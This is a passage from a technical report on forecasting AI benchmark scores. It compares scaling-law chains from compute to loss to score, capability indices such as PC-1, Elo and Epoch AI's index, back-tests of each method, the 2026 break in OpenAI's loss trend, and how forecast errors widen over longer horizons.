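| 100 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.80 | 69.1 | 81.1 |

The floor of the loss is as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of a logistic curve, but here it matters much less. If the data end at 100 times the starting compute, the two forecasts differ by only 0.3 points for the next tenfold increase, and they move far apart only as compute grows without bound.

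An error in the compute figure also has little effect on the predicted score. Outsiders often have to estimate the compute of commercial models, but in the example, using 2,000 times the starting compute instead of 1,000 times raises the predicted score by only 1.1 points. The error in the score is the error in the loss multiplied by the slope of the second curve, kγ·exp(−γL). At a loss of 2.5, the slope is 0.33, so an error of 0.05 in the forecast loss changes the predicted score by 1.6 points.

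This method makes the strong assumption that both formulas are correct and their constants stay fixed. Better data or a better training method lowers λ, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Post-training can raise the score while the loss stays the same. The constants in the second formula also depend on which tasks the forecaster averages and which text they use to measure the loss.

### A successful test on an average of 17 tasks

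Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections to test the whole chain. They fitted the loss formula to five small models that took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute. To fit the link from loss to score, they added one larger model, which brought the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. That model took about 20 times as much compute as all the models used in the fit combined.

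The error is small for such a long extrapolation. But the hidden models differed from the visible ones only in size and number of training tokens. The same team trained them all by the same method, and the prediction was for models trained on the same text. A forecaster predicting next year's frontier score can't assume these conditions will hold. The largest model in the test was also trained with only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which was small for a commercial model even in 2024.

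The choice of tasks also made the scores easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This rule involves no hindsight, since it relies on the results of small models. But it removes the tasks on which small models can only guess, which are the hardest to forecast because chance-level scores contain no information about when scores will start to rise.

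### How often single tasks follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined each of the 46 tasks separately. On 18 of them (39%), the scores closely followed the expected curve, lying near a straight line once the loss was suitably transformed. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, or first better and then worse. On others, the scores were very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

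Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39% by sorting tasks by the shape of their complete data. They held no scores back, so the figure doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. A task outside the 18 might still be predictable with a different curve, and the trend for a task among them might bend beyond the largest model. Their count also includes the 29 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had set aside, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. The full list of 46 is the more relevant sample for a forecaster interested in one particular task, who can't choose an easier one.

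A more worrying problem for the method is that the curves can change when only the text used to measure the loss changes. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was measured on program code.

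They also compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one group's data but went up and down in the other's, which had fewer answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one data set, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.

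### Does one gain predict the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post, ran a simpler test using published results for PaLM, a Google language model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. For each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, it compared the gain from the small to the middle model with the gain from the middle to the large one. The first gain accounted for only 4% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.04), though a large first gain should usually precede a large second gain if some tasks are easy for larger models to learn and others hard. The results were similar for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

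This effectively tests the same-gain baseline with model size in place of time, and the baseline fails badly. Critics replied in the comments that the design had hidden the pattern. Raw percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, a task with few questions has a large sampling error, and each model is a single training run that might have come out slightly differently. Comparing just two steps leaves all that noise in, whereas fitting a curve through many models would average much of it out.

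The post then repeated the Gopher comparison with logits and still found no correlation. Noise alone should produce a negative correlation rather than zero (−0.5 if all three scores are equally noisy), because the middle model's score enters both gains with opposite signs. If that score happens to be 5 points too high on a task, the first gain is 5 points too large and the second 5 points too small.

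But another commenter pointed out that if noise pushes the correlation below zero and the observed value is about zero, something real must be pushing it back up. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. One of the critics also thought that the PaLM gains did correlate positively when measured in logits. I find the critics more convincing on what a forecaster should conclude, which is that one gain on one task is nearly useless for predicting the next.

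 The post leaves open how well a curve through many models would do.

### Why accuracy is less regular than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where performance stops changing predictably with scale. They ran five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and examined, for each question, the steps that convert a model's probabilities into a right or wrong score.

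The first quantity is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it might write next. The tester converts this log back into a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the listed choices to get the correct answer's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer rose steadily with compute for most questions, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of them. When that probability was converted to a share of the total probability of the listed choices, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

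Accuracy is hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 12% but one of the wrong ones 15%, so it gets the question wrong. The loss on the correct answer has improved from 3.22 to 2.12, while accuracy has fallen from 1 to 0. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute, which the usual scaling laws don't cover.

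Replacing all-or-nothing marking with a smoother score doesn't solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities. It was no more regular than the shares it is computed from, because those shares already depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Their explanation applies to multiple-choice tests of pretrained models and doesn't directly cover tasks on which a model writes a program or works through a long problem.

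### Why averages are easier to predict

Averaging removes much of this irregularity. A tempting wrong answer on one question, or an odd format in one task, has little to do with the next, so the resulting errors partly cancel. If the forecasts for n tasks have errors of typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two tasks, the typical error of the average is

σ·√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

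If the predictions for 17 tasks are each off by 5 points and the errors are uncorrelated, the predicted average is off by only 1.2 points. Sudden jumps also matter less in an average. If one of the 17 tasks jumps by 60 points, the average rises by 3.5, and if the tasks jump at different model sizes, the average rises fairly smoothly.

Errors shared across tasks do not cancel in the average. If the errors on different tasks have a correlation of just 0.2, the average is off by 2.5 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring that below 2.2. A new training method that raises most scores at once, as reasoning training did in 2024, causes this kind of error. Even with an accurate forecast of the average, a forecaster has little idea of the score on any one task.

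### Testing whether the link from compute to score lasts

Gadre and colleagues tested only models that one team had built using one method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models from many developers, who had trained them further in many different ways. It estimated the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, without using the loss.

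Models with the same compute vary widely in score, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a boundary that 98% of models should fall on or below. They prefer this to the single best score, which may be an outlier. The boundary is a logistic curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, H is its height, and β, which cannot be negative, sets how steeply it rises. Fitting the curve means minimizing a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. With that ratio, the best curve has 98% of the scores under it.

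They divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, giving three tests for each of six benchmarks. The main measure was coverage error, the share of new models on or below the old boundary minus the intended 98%.

The coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, too many of the new models scored above the old boundary, most clearly in the earliest pair, and the boundary kept rising over time. The same problem was milder on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

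The 2-point limit can only rule out boundaries that are too low. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a boundary aimed at 98% can never be more than 2 points over, and even a useless boundary drawn at a score of 100% would pass. The limit also allows an error of −2, which means that 4% of the new models beat the boundary, twice the intended share. The pinball loss is a useful second check because it also penalizes a boundary that is needlessly high. The table gives both measures, averaged over the six benchmarks and three pairs.

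| Boundary | Coverage error, same period (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) | Pinball loss, next period (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.12 | 3.60 | 6.23 |
| One constant per compute range | 1.66 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| Logistic curve | 1.84 | 2.21 | 4.93 |

Knowing a model's training compute improves the predictions. The logistic curve has 21% lower pinball loss and 39% lower coverage error than the constant. The shape of the curve hardly matters, since even the crude method of using one constant per compute range comes close on pinball loss. That method has the lowest coverage error on the models used for fitting, but the highest of the three compute-based methods on the next period.

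These tests measure how stable the boundary is from one quarter to the next, at amounts of compute for which scores already existed. Zhang and colleagues scored each boundary only within the range of compute that both periods shared, expressly to avoid extrapolation, so the tests cannot show whether the boundary extends to larger models. Forecasting the frontier usually requires going beyond the largest model so far, where the height of the curve is again a guess. The stable results also come from open models, over less than a year.

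Later training may explain why mathematics differs from the other subjects. Pretrained models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so later training can add little, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Developers were improving later training quickly, so it makes sense that the boundary moves most where the score depends most on that training. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, Zhang and colleagues put the boundary at 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro, and the MMLU-Pro figure is likely to stay valid for longer.

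### The break in the loss trend in 2026

Training loss is more predictable than benchmark scores, but its trend over time can also break. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of these losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

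Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis of the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All were scored on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

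These two slopes allow a rough back-test. Extending the old line nine months past the breakpoint gives a predicted fall of 0.017, but the new line fell by 0.117. The error of 0.10 equals about four and a half years of progress at the old pace, so on this series a straight line fitted to more than three years of data failed within a year.

The factor of seven is uncertain. The second line is based on a few models from a single year, and METR chose the breakpoint after seeing the whole series. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. It reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

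A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might explain part of the break. It was introduced with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models' losses would look too high and the trend before 2026 too flat. That would inflate the ratio of the two slopes but would not explain a steep fall in loss among models that share the new tokenizer.

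The scaling law relates loss to compute, while OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so none of this refutes the law. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on that axis. Under the law, if compute grows by a constant factor each year and the method stays the same, the yearly falls in loss should shrink. A sevenfold acceleration means compute grew much faster, the methods improved, or both.

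gw (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, combines the two explanations in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied its saved-up research and unused compute all at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catch-up, and extending it would be as risky as extending the flat stretch was. At Anthropic, compute alone seems an unlikely cause. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including ones that advanced the frontier.

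### When loss and scores part ways

Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's loss would have been a poor guide to its models' scores. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, while the models improved enormously. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, gives the reason: the loss comes from the pretrained model, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The reply compares losses with a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures for four OpenAI models:

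| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. A loss-to-score curve fitted before September 2024 could not have separated these models correctly.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimated how fast the link between loss and ability changes for open models. It compared reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose over time at 52% of the pace of the open-model frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The choice of text for measuring the loss made little difference. If that holds, after a year a curve from loss to ability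 gives forecasts that are too low by about half of the frontier's yearly gain. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

In 2026 the opposite mismatch appeared at OpenAI. The loss began to fall faster, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break. A forecaster who fed the new losses into an old curve would therefore have predicted a surge in ability that the indices don't show. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens before they answer. Progress of that kind can raise benchmark scores without any change in the loss. If it slowed just as the loss began to fall faster, the indices could keep rising at their old pace.

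## Predicting scores through a general capability index

A capability index is a single number for a model's general ability. Researchers compute it from the results of finished models, so unlike training loss, it reflects what developers add after pretraining. A forecaster can extend the trend in the index and then convert the extended value into a score on a particular benchmark.

### How the two steps work

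Let x be the input, either a release date or the logarithm of training compute, and let z be the index. The first step is a straight line fitted to frontier models, and the second is a logistic curve that turns the index into a score y between 0 and 1:

z = c·x + d

y = σ(e·z + f), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Putting the first formula into the second gives

y = σ(ec·x + ed + f)

This is again a logistic curve in x, the same shape as a direct fit of scores to dates, so the two steps change only the data that determine the curve. Its growth rate is now the product of c, which comes from the whole history of the index, and e, which comes from every model scored on the benchmark. A benchmark released six months ago may have only two or three frontier scores, but researchers can run dozens of older and weaker models on it to estimate e and f.

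In an invented example, the frontier of the index is 130 and rises 10 points a year, and the logit of the benchmark score is 0.15(z − 140), where z is the index value. The forecast frontier score is 18% today, 50% in a year and 82% in two years.

Errors in the first step can become large in the second. At the middle of this curve, each additional index point raises the score by 3.75 percentage points. If the index rises by 14 points in the first year instead of 10, the score reaches 65% instead of 50%.

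### Three ways to measure general ability

The oldest of the three indices comes from principal component analysis. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, subtracts each column's mean, and finds the weighted sum of the columns, with squared weights adding up to 1, that varies most between models. That sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

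In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) computed these components for 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three components together for about 97%. PC-1 was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second component gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly to programming.

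Computing PC-1 requires running every model on every benchmark in the table, and the index stops rising when all of those benchmarks saturate.

Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, converts the votes into Elo ratings, which can serve as a capability index with no ceiling. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. Nobody needs to run a benchmark, and nearly every commercial model has a rating. But a rating only measures a model relative to others in the pool, so an Elo forecast for next year refers to today's pool, which will have changed by then. Users may also vote for an answer because of its style. In the data from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025), Elo and PC-1 are related but far from interchangeable, with an R² of 0.74.

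Epoch AI's index works with an incomplete table. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If α is 3, a model half a unit above D scores 82%. Epoch AI estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. An early model and a recent one may have no informative benchmark in common, but they can still be placed on the same scale because models released between them were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

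The scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of this scale, because predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models have meaning, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data.

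Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change older models' index scores by a few points. The tester therefore has to refit the index at each cut-off, using only the benchmark scores available then.

### What one number leaves out

Models with the same general ability can have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, Epoch AI's formula predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. In an earlier analysis of much the same data, Epoch AI found a second component with the same pattern, in which models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

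These differences matter more for frontier scores than for typical ones. The second step fits a curve through all models, so it predicts the score of a typical model of a given ability, but the record usually belongs to a model that is unusually good at that benchmark. Suppose five developers release models of equal general ability, and their scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the five will on average score almost 6 points above the curve, so a two-step forecast of the record will on average be too low by that amount, even if the index forecast is perfect.

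Forecasts can also be too low for new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models do well on them yet. The paper also suggests that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better when a single number describes that benchmark poorly.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues proposed using their components in place of training compute. Within a model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). But some families were much more capable than others at the same compute, so compute predicted ability poorly when the data mixed families.

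For their main tests, they split the 77 models by training compute. They fitted a logistic curve from the first three components to the score on a new task, using the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). They then used the curve to predict the scores of the 30 held-out models.

Ruan and colleagues chose tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The tasks included four from BIG-bench: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than either compute or model size did. On the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cut-off to a quarter of the usual compute, because many of the visible models would otherwise have been close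 to perfect already, making the test trivial.

One of the fitted formulas shows why such a task can appear to jump. For unscrambling words it is

logit of the score = 2.00·log₁₀(C̄) − 6.11

where C̄ is the compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question. At the compute of Llama 2 7B the formula gives 9%, at that of Llama 2 70B it gives 44%, and with ten times as much again it gives 85%. Someone who saw only those three points might call it a sudden leap, but the curve is smooth and dozens of models from other families fill in the gaps.

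The second set of tests used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Ruan and colleagues hid the top tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate even though the visible models scored more than 10 points lower. With so few hidden models, however, the result is closer to a case study than a measurement of typical error. When they hid the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low. They could not compare these results with forecasts based on compute, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not disclosed how much they used.

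The paper varied the cut-off and the number of components, since either choice could have favored the method. With three components, the method beat compute in most set-ups, but its results were less reliable with only one. This is a reason for some caution about using PC-1 on its own, as later forecasters did.

Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was over 400 times the cut-off. The predictions held up well for the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for grade-school mathematics with plain prompts, but still better than predictions based on compute.

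Registering the formulas in advance ruled out hindsight, but they require a model's scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. Those scores were not available for Llama 3.1 405B until its release, so the formulas could not produce a forecast for it in May 2024. The test therefore supports only the second step, predicting a particular score from general ability.

### A back-test of six routes

Pimpale and colleagues tested both steps together. They compared predictions from release date and from training compute, using each directly, through PC-1 and through Elo. For models trained on more text than is efficient for their size, they counted only the compute that an efficiently trained model would need to reach the same loss.

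The backtest used data from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open models on six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. It covered the 38 models that had all six scores, an Elo rating and training details. These were sorted by release date, from early 2023 to autumn 2024, and divided into four groups of about equal size. The expanding-window test had three rounds, each predicting the next group from all the earlier ones.

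They first tested the second step alone, using each new model's actual index value to predict its benchmark scores. PC-1 had an RMSE of 0.068, Elo 0.080, compute 0.102 and release date 0.146. To keep the scores being predicted out of the input, they excluded the target benchmark from PC-1 and computed the weights only from models visible at the time. Release date had the largest error because the test included all models, and developers release small, weak models alongside their best ones.

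The full routes start from date or compute and end with a benchmark score. For these, Pimpale and colleagues counted errors only on frontier models:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Predicting PC-1 from date, and then scores from PC-1, gave the lowest error, about a third lower than predicting scores directly from date. Using an index reduced the error in three of the four cases. The exception was predicting from compute through Elo, which had by far the highest error of the six methods, even though a straight line fitted Elo against compute well over the full data (R² above 0.91). One possible reason is that users' votes depend heavily on the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, which the compute figures leave out.

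The ranking depends on very few models. In the published scores, only four models set a new record on MMLU-Pro after the first group: Qwen1.5 32B with 45%, Llama 3 70B with 52%, Qwen2 72B with 54% and Qwen2.5 72B with 56%. On MuSR, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model reached 51% in January 2024 and no later model in the data beat it, so the later rounds had no new record to predict. Over all six benchmarks and three rounds there were only about 16 new records by date, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B set half of them. If one of those two models had come out three months later, the ranking of the routes might have been different.

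The two columns are also harder to compare than the rows, because they need not contain the same models. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no model with a smaller input value scored higher. When the input is date, the frontier models are the record-setters, but when it is compute, they are the models that did best for the size of their training run.

Pimpale and colleagues note that some test rounds covered only about two months and that they have little evidence about longer lead times. Over such short periods, the no-change baseline is hard to beat. Their comparison doesn't include it, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. Carrying each record forward unchanged until the end of the next round gives an RMSE of roughly 0.07 to 0.12, depending on where the groups divide and how one averages the errors. The best route's RMSE of 0.082 is within that range.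 The test is reasonable evidence that using an index improves on fitting dates directly, but it does not establish that any of the six routes beats assuming no progress for a few months.

Some of the MATH Level 5 scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5 72B has the highest Elo of the 38 models but scores only 1%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scores 17%. Several other Qwen and Gemma models score near zero too. The automatic marking probably failed to recognise correct answers. These low scores don't affect the direct routes, which fit only frontier models, but they lower the forecasts of the two-step routes, which fit their second curve to all models.

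Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from date, then the score from Elo. For example, they predicted that agents with strong elicitation would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. PC-1 had done better in the back-test, but many commercial models lacked some of the scores it requires, and their developers no longer disclosed training compute. The back-test used open models answering questions, so it did not test the method on the mostly closed models working as agents that these forecasts cover.

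Their own runs on SWE-bench Verified suggest that Elo is a weaker guide there. With the same simple set of tools, three models with nearly equal ratings had very different results:

| Model | Elo | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1285 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 7.8 |

No curve from Elo to score can fit all three, so a forecaster who knew next year's best Elo exactly would still face a wide range of possible scores.

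### When the trend in the index changed

The first step assumes that the index rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's index roughly did so from 2023 to late 2025, when the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test the straight line as a forecast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the trend before September 2024 and extends it by a year.

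The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that raised the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, and the first appeared within two weeks of the cut-off. Epoch AI chose the date for that reason and calls it in some sense the most pessimistic choice. The result therefore measures how badly a known change in training methods disrupts the trend, not how large the error typically is.

Epoch AI also fitted two straight lines to the series and found that the best fit had a break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. A forecaster who missed this change would have underestimated later progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024. Extending that at the older slope gives about 2.21 for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with 2.65. The shortfall of 0.44 units is nearly eight months of progress at the newer slope. A line fitted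 in September 2024 would probably have done better, because it would have included several months of faster growth.

If a benchmark has an α of 3 and a forecast frontier score of 50%, the true score is 79% when capability is 0.44 units higher than forecast.

It is less certain that the break was real. Epoch AI tested its detector on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and the detector still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the detector's threshold of 2.

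Later data also show an acceleration. Using models dating back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimates that the rescaled index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the older slope is less reliable than the newer one. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI, but that break came in October. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration comes from a flaw in one index, but the two series are not independent because they cover many of the same models.

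After a break, a forecaster cannot tell from past data whether to fit a line to the whole series or only to the recent points. A line through the whole series averages the two slopes and will be too low if the faster pace lasts. A line through the recent points follows the faster pace, but it rests on fewer models and will be too high if the speed-up was temporary.

### Filling in a missing score and forecasting a new model

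Capability indices often look more accurate than they are as forecasting tools, because many tests predict a missing score for a model that already exists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a system called BenchPress for this purpose. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found values for only 23.3% of the cells. BenchPress converts percentages to logits, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts each empty cell as

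overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + interaction

The model's offset is essentially its general ability. The interaction uses two more numbers per model and two per benchmark to capture specialties such as coding. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

That is useful to a developer who wants to avoid running an expensive benchmark. But the model's ability could already be estimated from the other half of its scores. A forecaster looking a year ahead has no scores from the model and must first predict its ability. In the invented example at the start of this section, a 4-point error in the forecast index shifts the predicted score by about 15 points, three times the typical 5-point error in the second step. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is about 16 points, and perfecting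 the second step would only reduce it to about 15.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a test closer to forecasting on 27 newly released models. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only on models released earlier, then revealed some of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of that improvement arises because the median error includes the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros among the 25 errors, so the median is only the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. This hardly affects the figure for one revealed score, which is the most relevant to forecasting, although even one score requires the model to exist.

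Outside knowledge can easily enter such tests. In another of their experiments, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them, which was slightly worse than BenchPress. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5 had learned about the models' reputations, or even the scores themselves, in training.

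The relationships between benchmarks also change over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, using three known scores for each model. Their predictions were significantly worse when they fitted BenchPress on the oldest third than on the middle third. A curve that predicts a benchmark score from general ability therefore becomes less reliable as the models it was fitted on get older, even if the forecast of general ability is right.

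## How errors grow the further ahead a forecast reaches

A trend line's forecast for two years from now usually misses by more than its forecast for next month. Part of the error is scatter, because models arrive irregularly and some are better than the trend suggests. Part comes from the slope, which the forecaster has to estimate from a few past scores. A small mistake in the slope produces a larger error the further the line is extended. The trend may also change after the cut-off, as it did when reasoning models appeared.

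Past scores are enough to calculate the likely size of errors from scatter and slope, but they provide little information about future changes. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistics blog Hyndsight, explains that prediction intervals usually allow only for random scatter, which leaves out slope errors as well as future changes. For exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting methods, it reports that intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes may contain only 71% to 87%.

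### A trend with random steps

Suppose a forecaster records the logit of the frontier score at the end of every quarter and calls it y. A simple model of progress is

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + e

Here μ is the average gain per quarter, and e is a random step with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent from one quarter to the next. This is a random walk with drift. The series has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line, so the gain from an unusually good model lasts.

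The forecaster averages the last m quarterly gains to get an estimate of μ, written μ̂, and forecasts y(t) + μ̂τ for τ quarters ahead. The outcome will be y(t) + μτ plus τ new random steps. Forecast minus outcome is therefore

error = τ(μ̂ − μ) − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_τ)

Variances of independent steps add up, so the τ future steps contribute τσ². An average of m steps has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the slope contributes τ²σ²/m. Past and future steps are independent of each other, which gives

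variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the errors for eight past quarters (m = 8) and a σ of 0.3 logits. They are standard deviations in logits. The last column converts the total error into a range of scores for a forecast of 50%, and about two thirds of outcomes should fall inside that range.

| Quarters ahead | Error from random steps | Error from the slope | Total error | Range around 50% |
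|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 42% to 58% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 38% to 62% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 32% to 68% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 23% to 77% |

A 95% range for eight quarters would run from 9% to 91%, which is close to no forecast at all.

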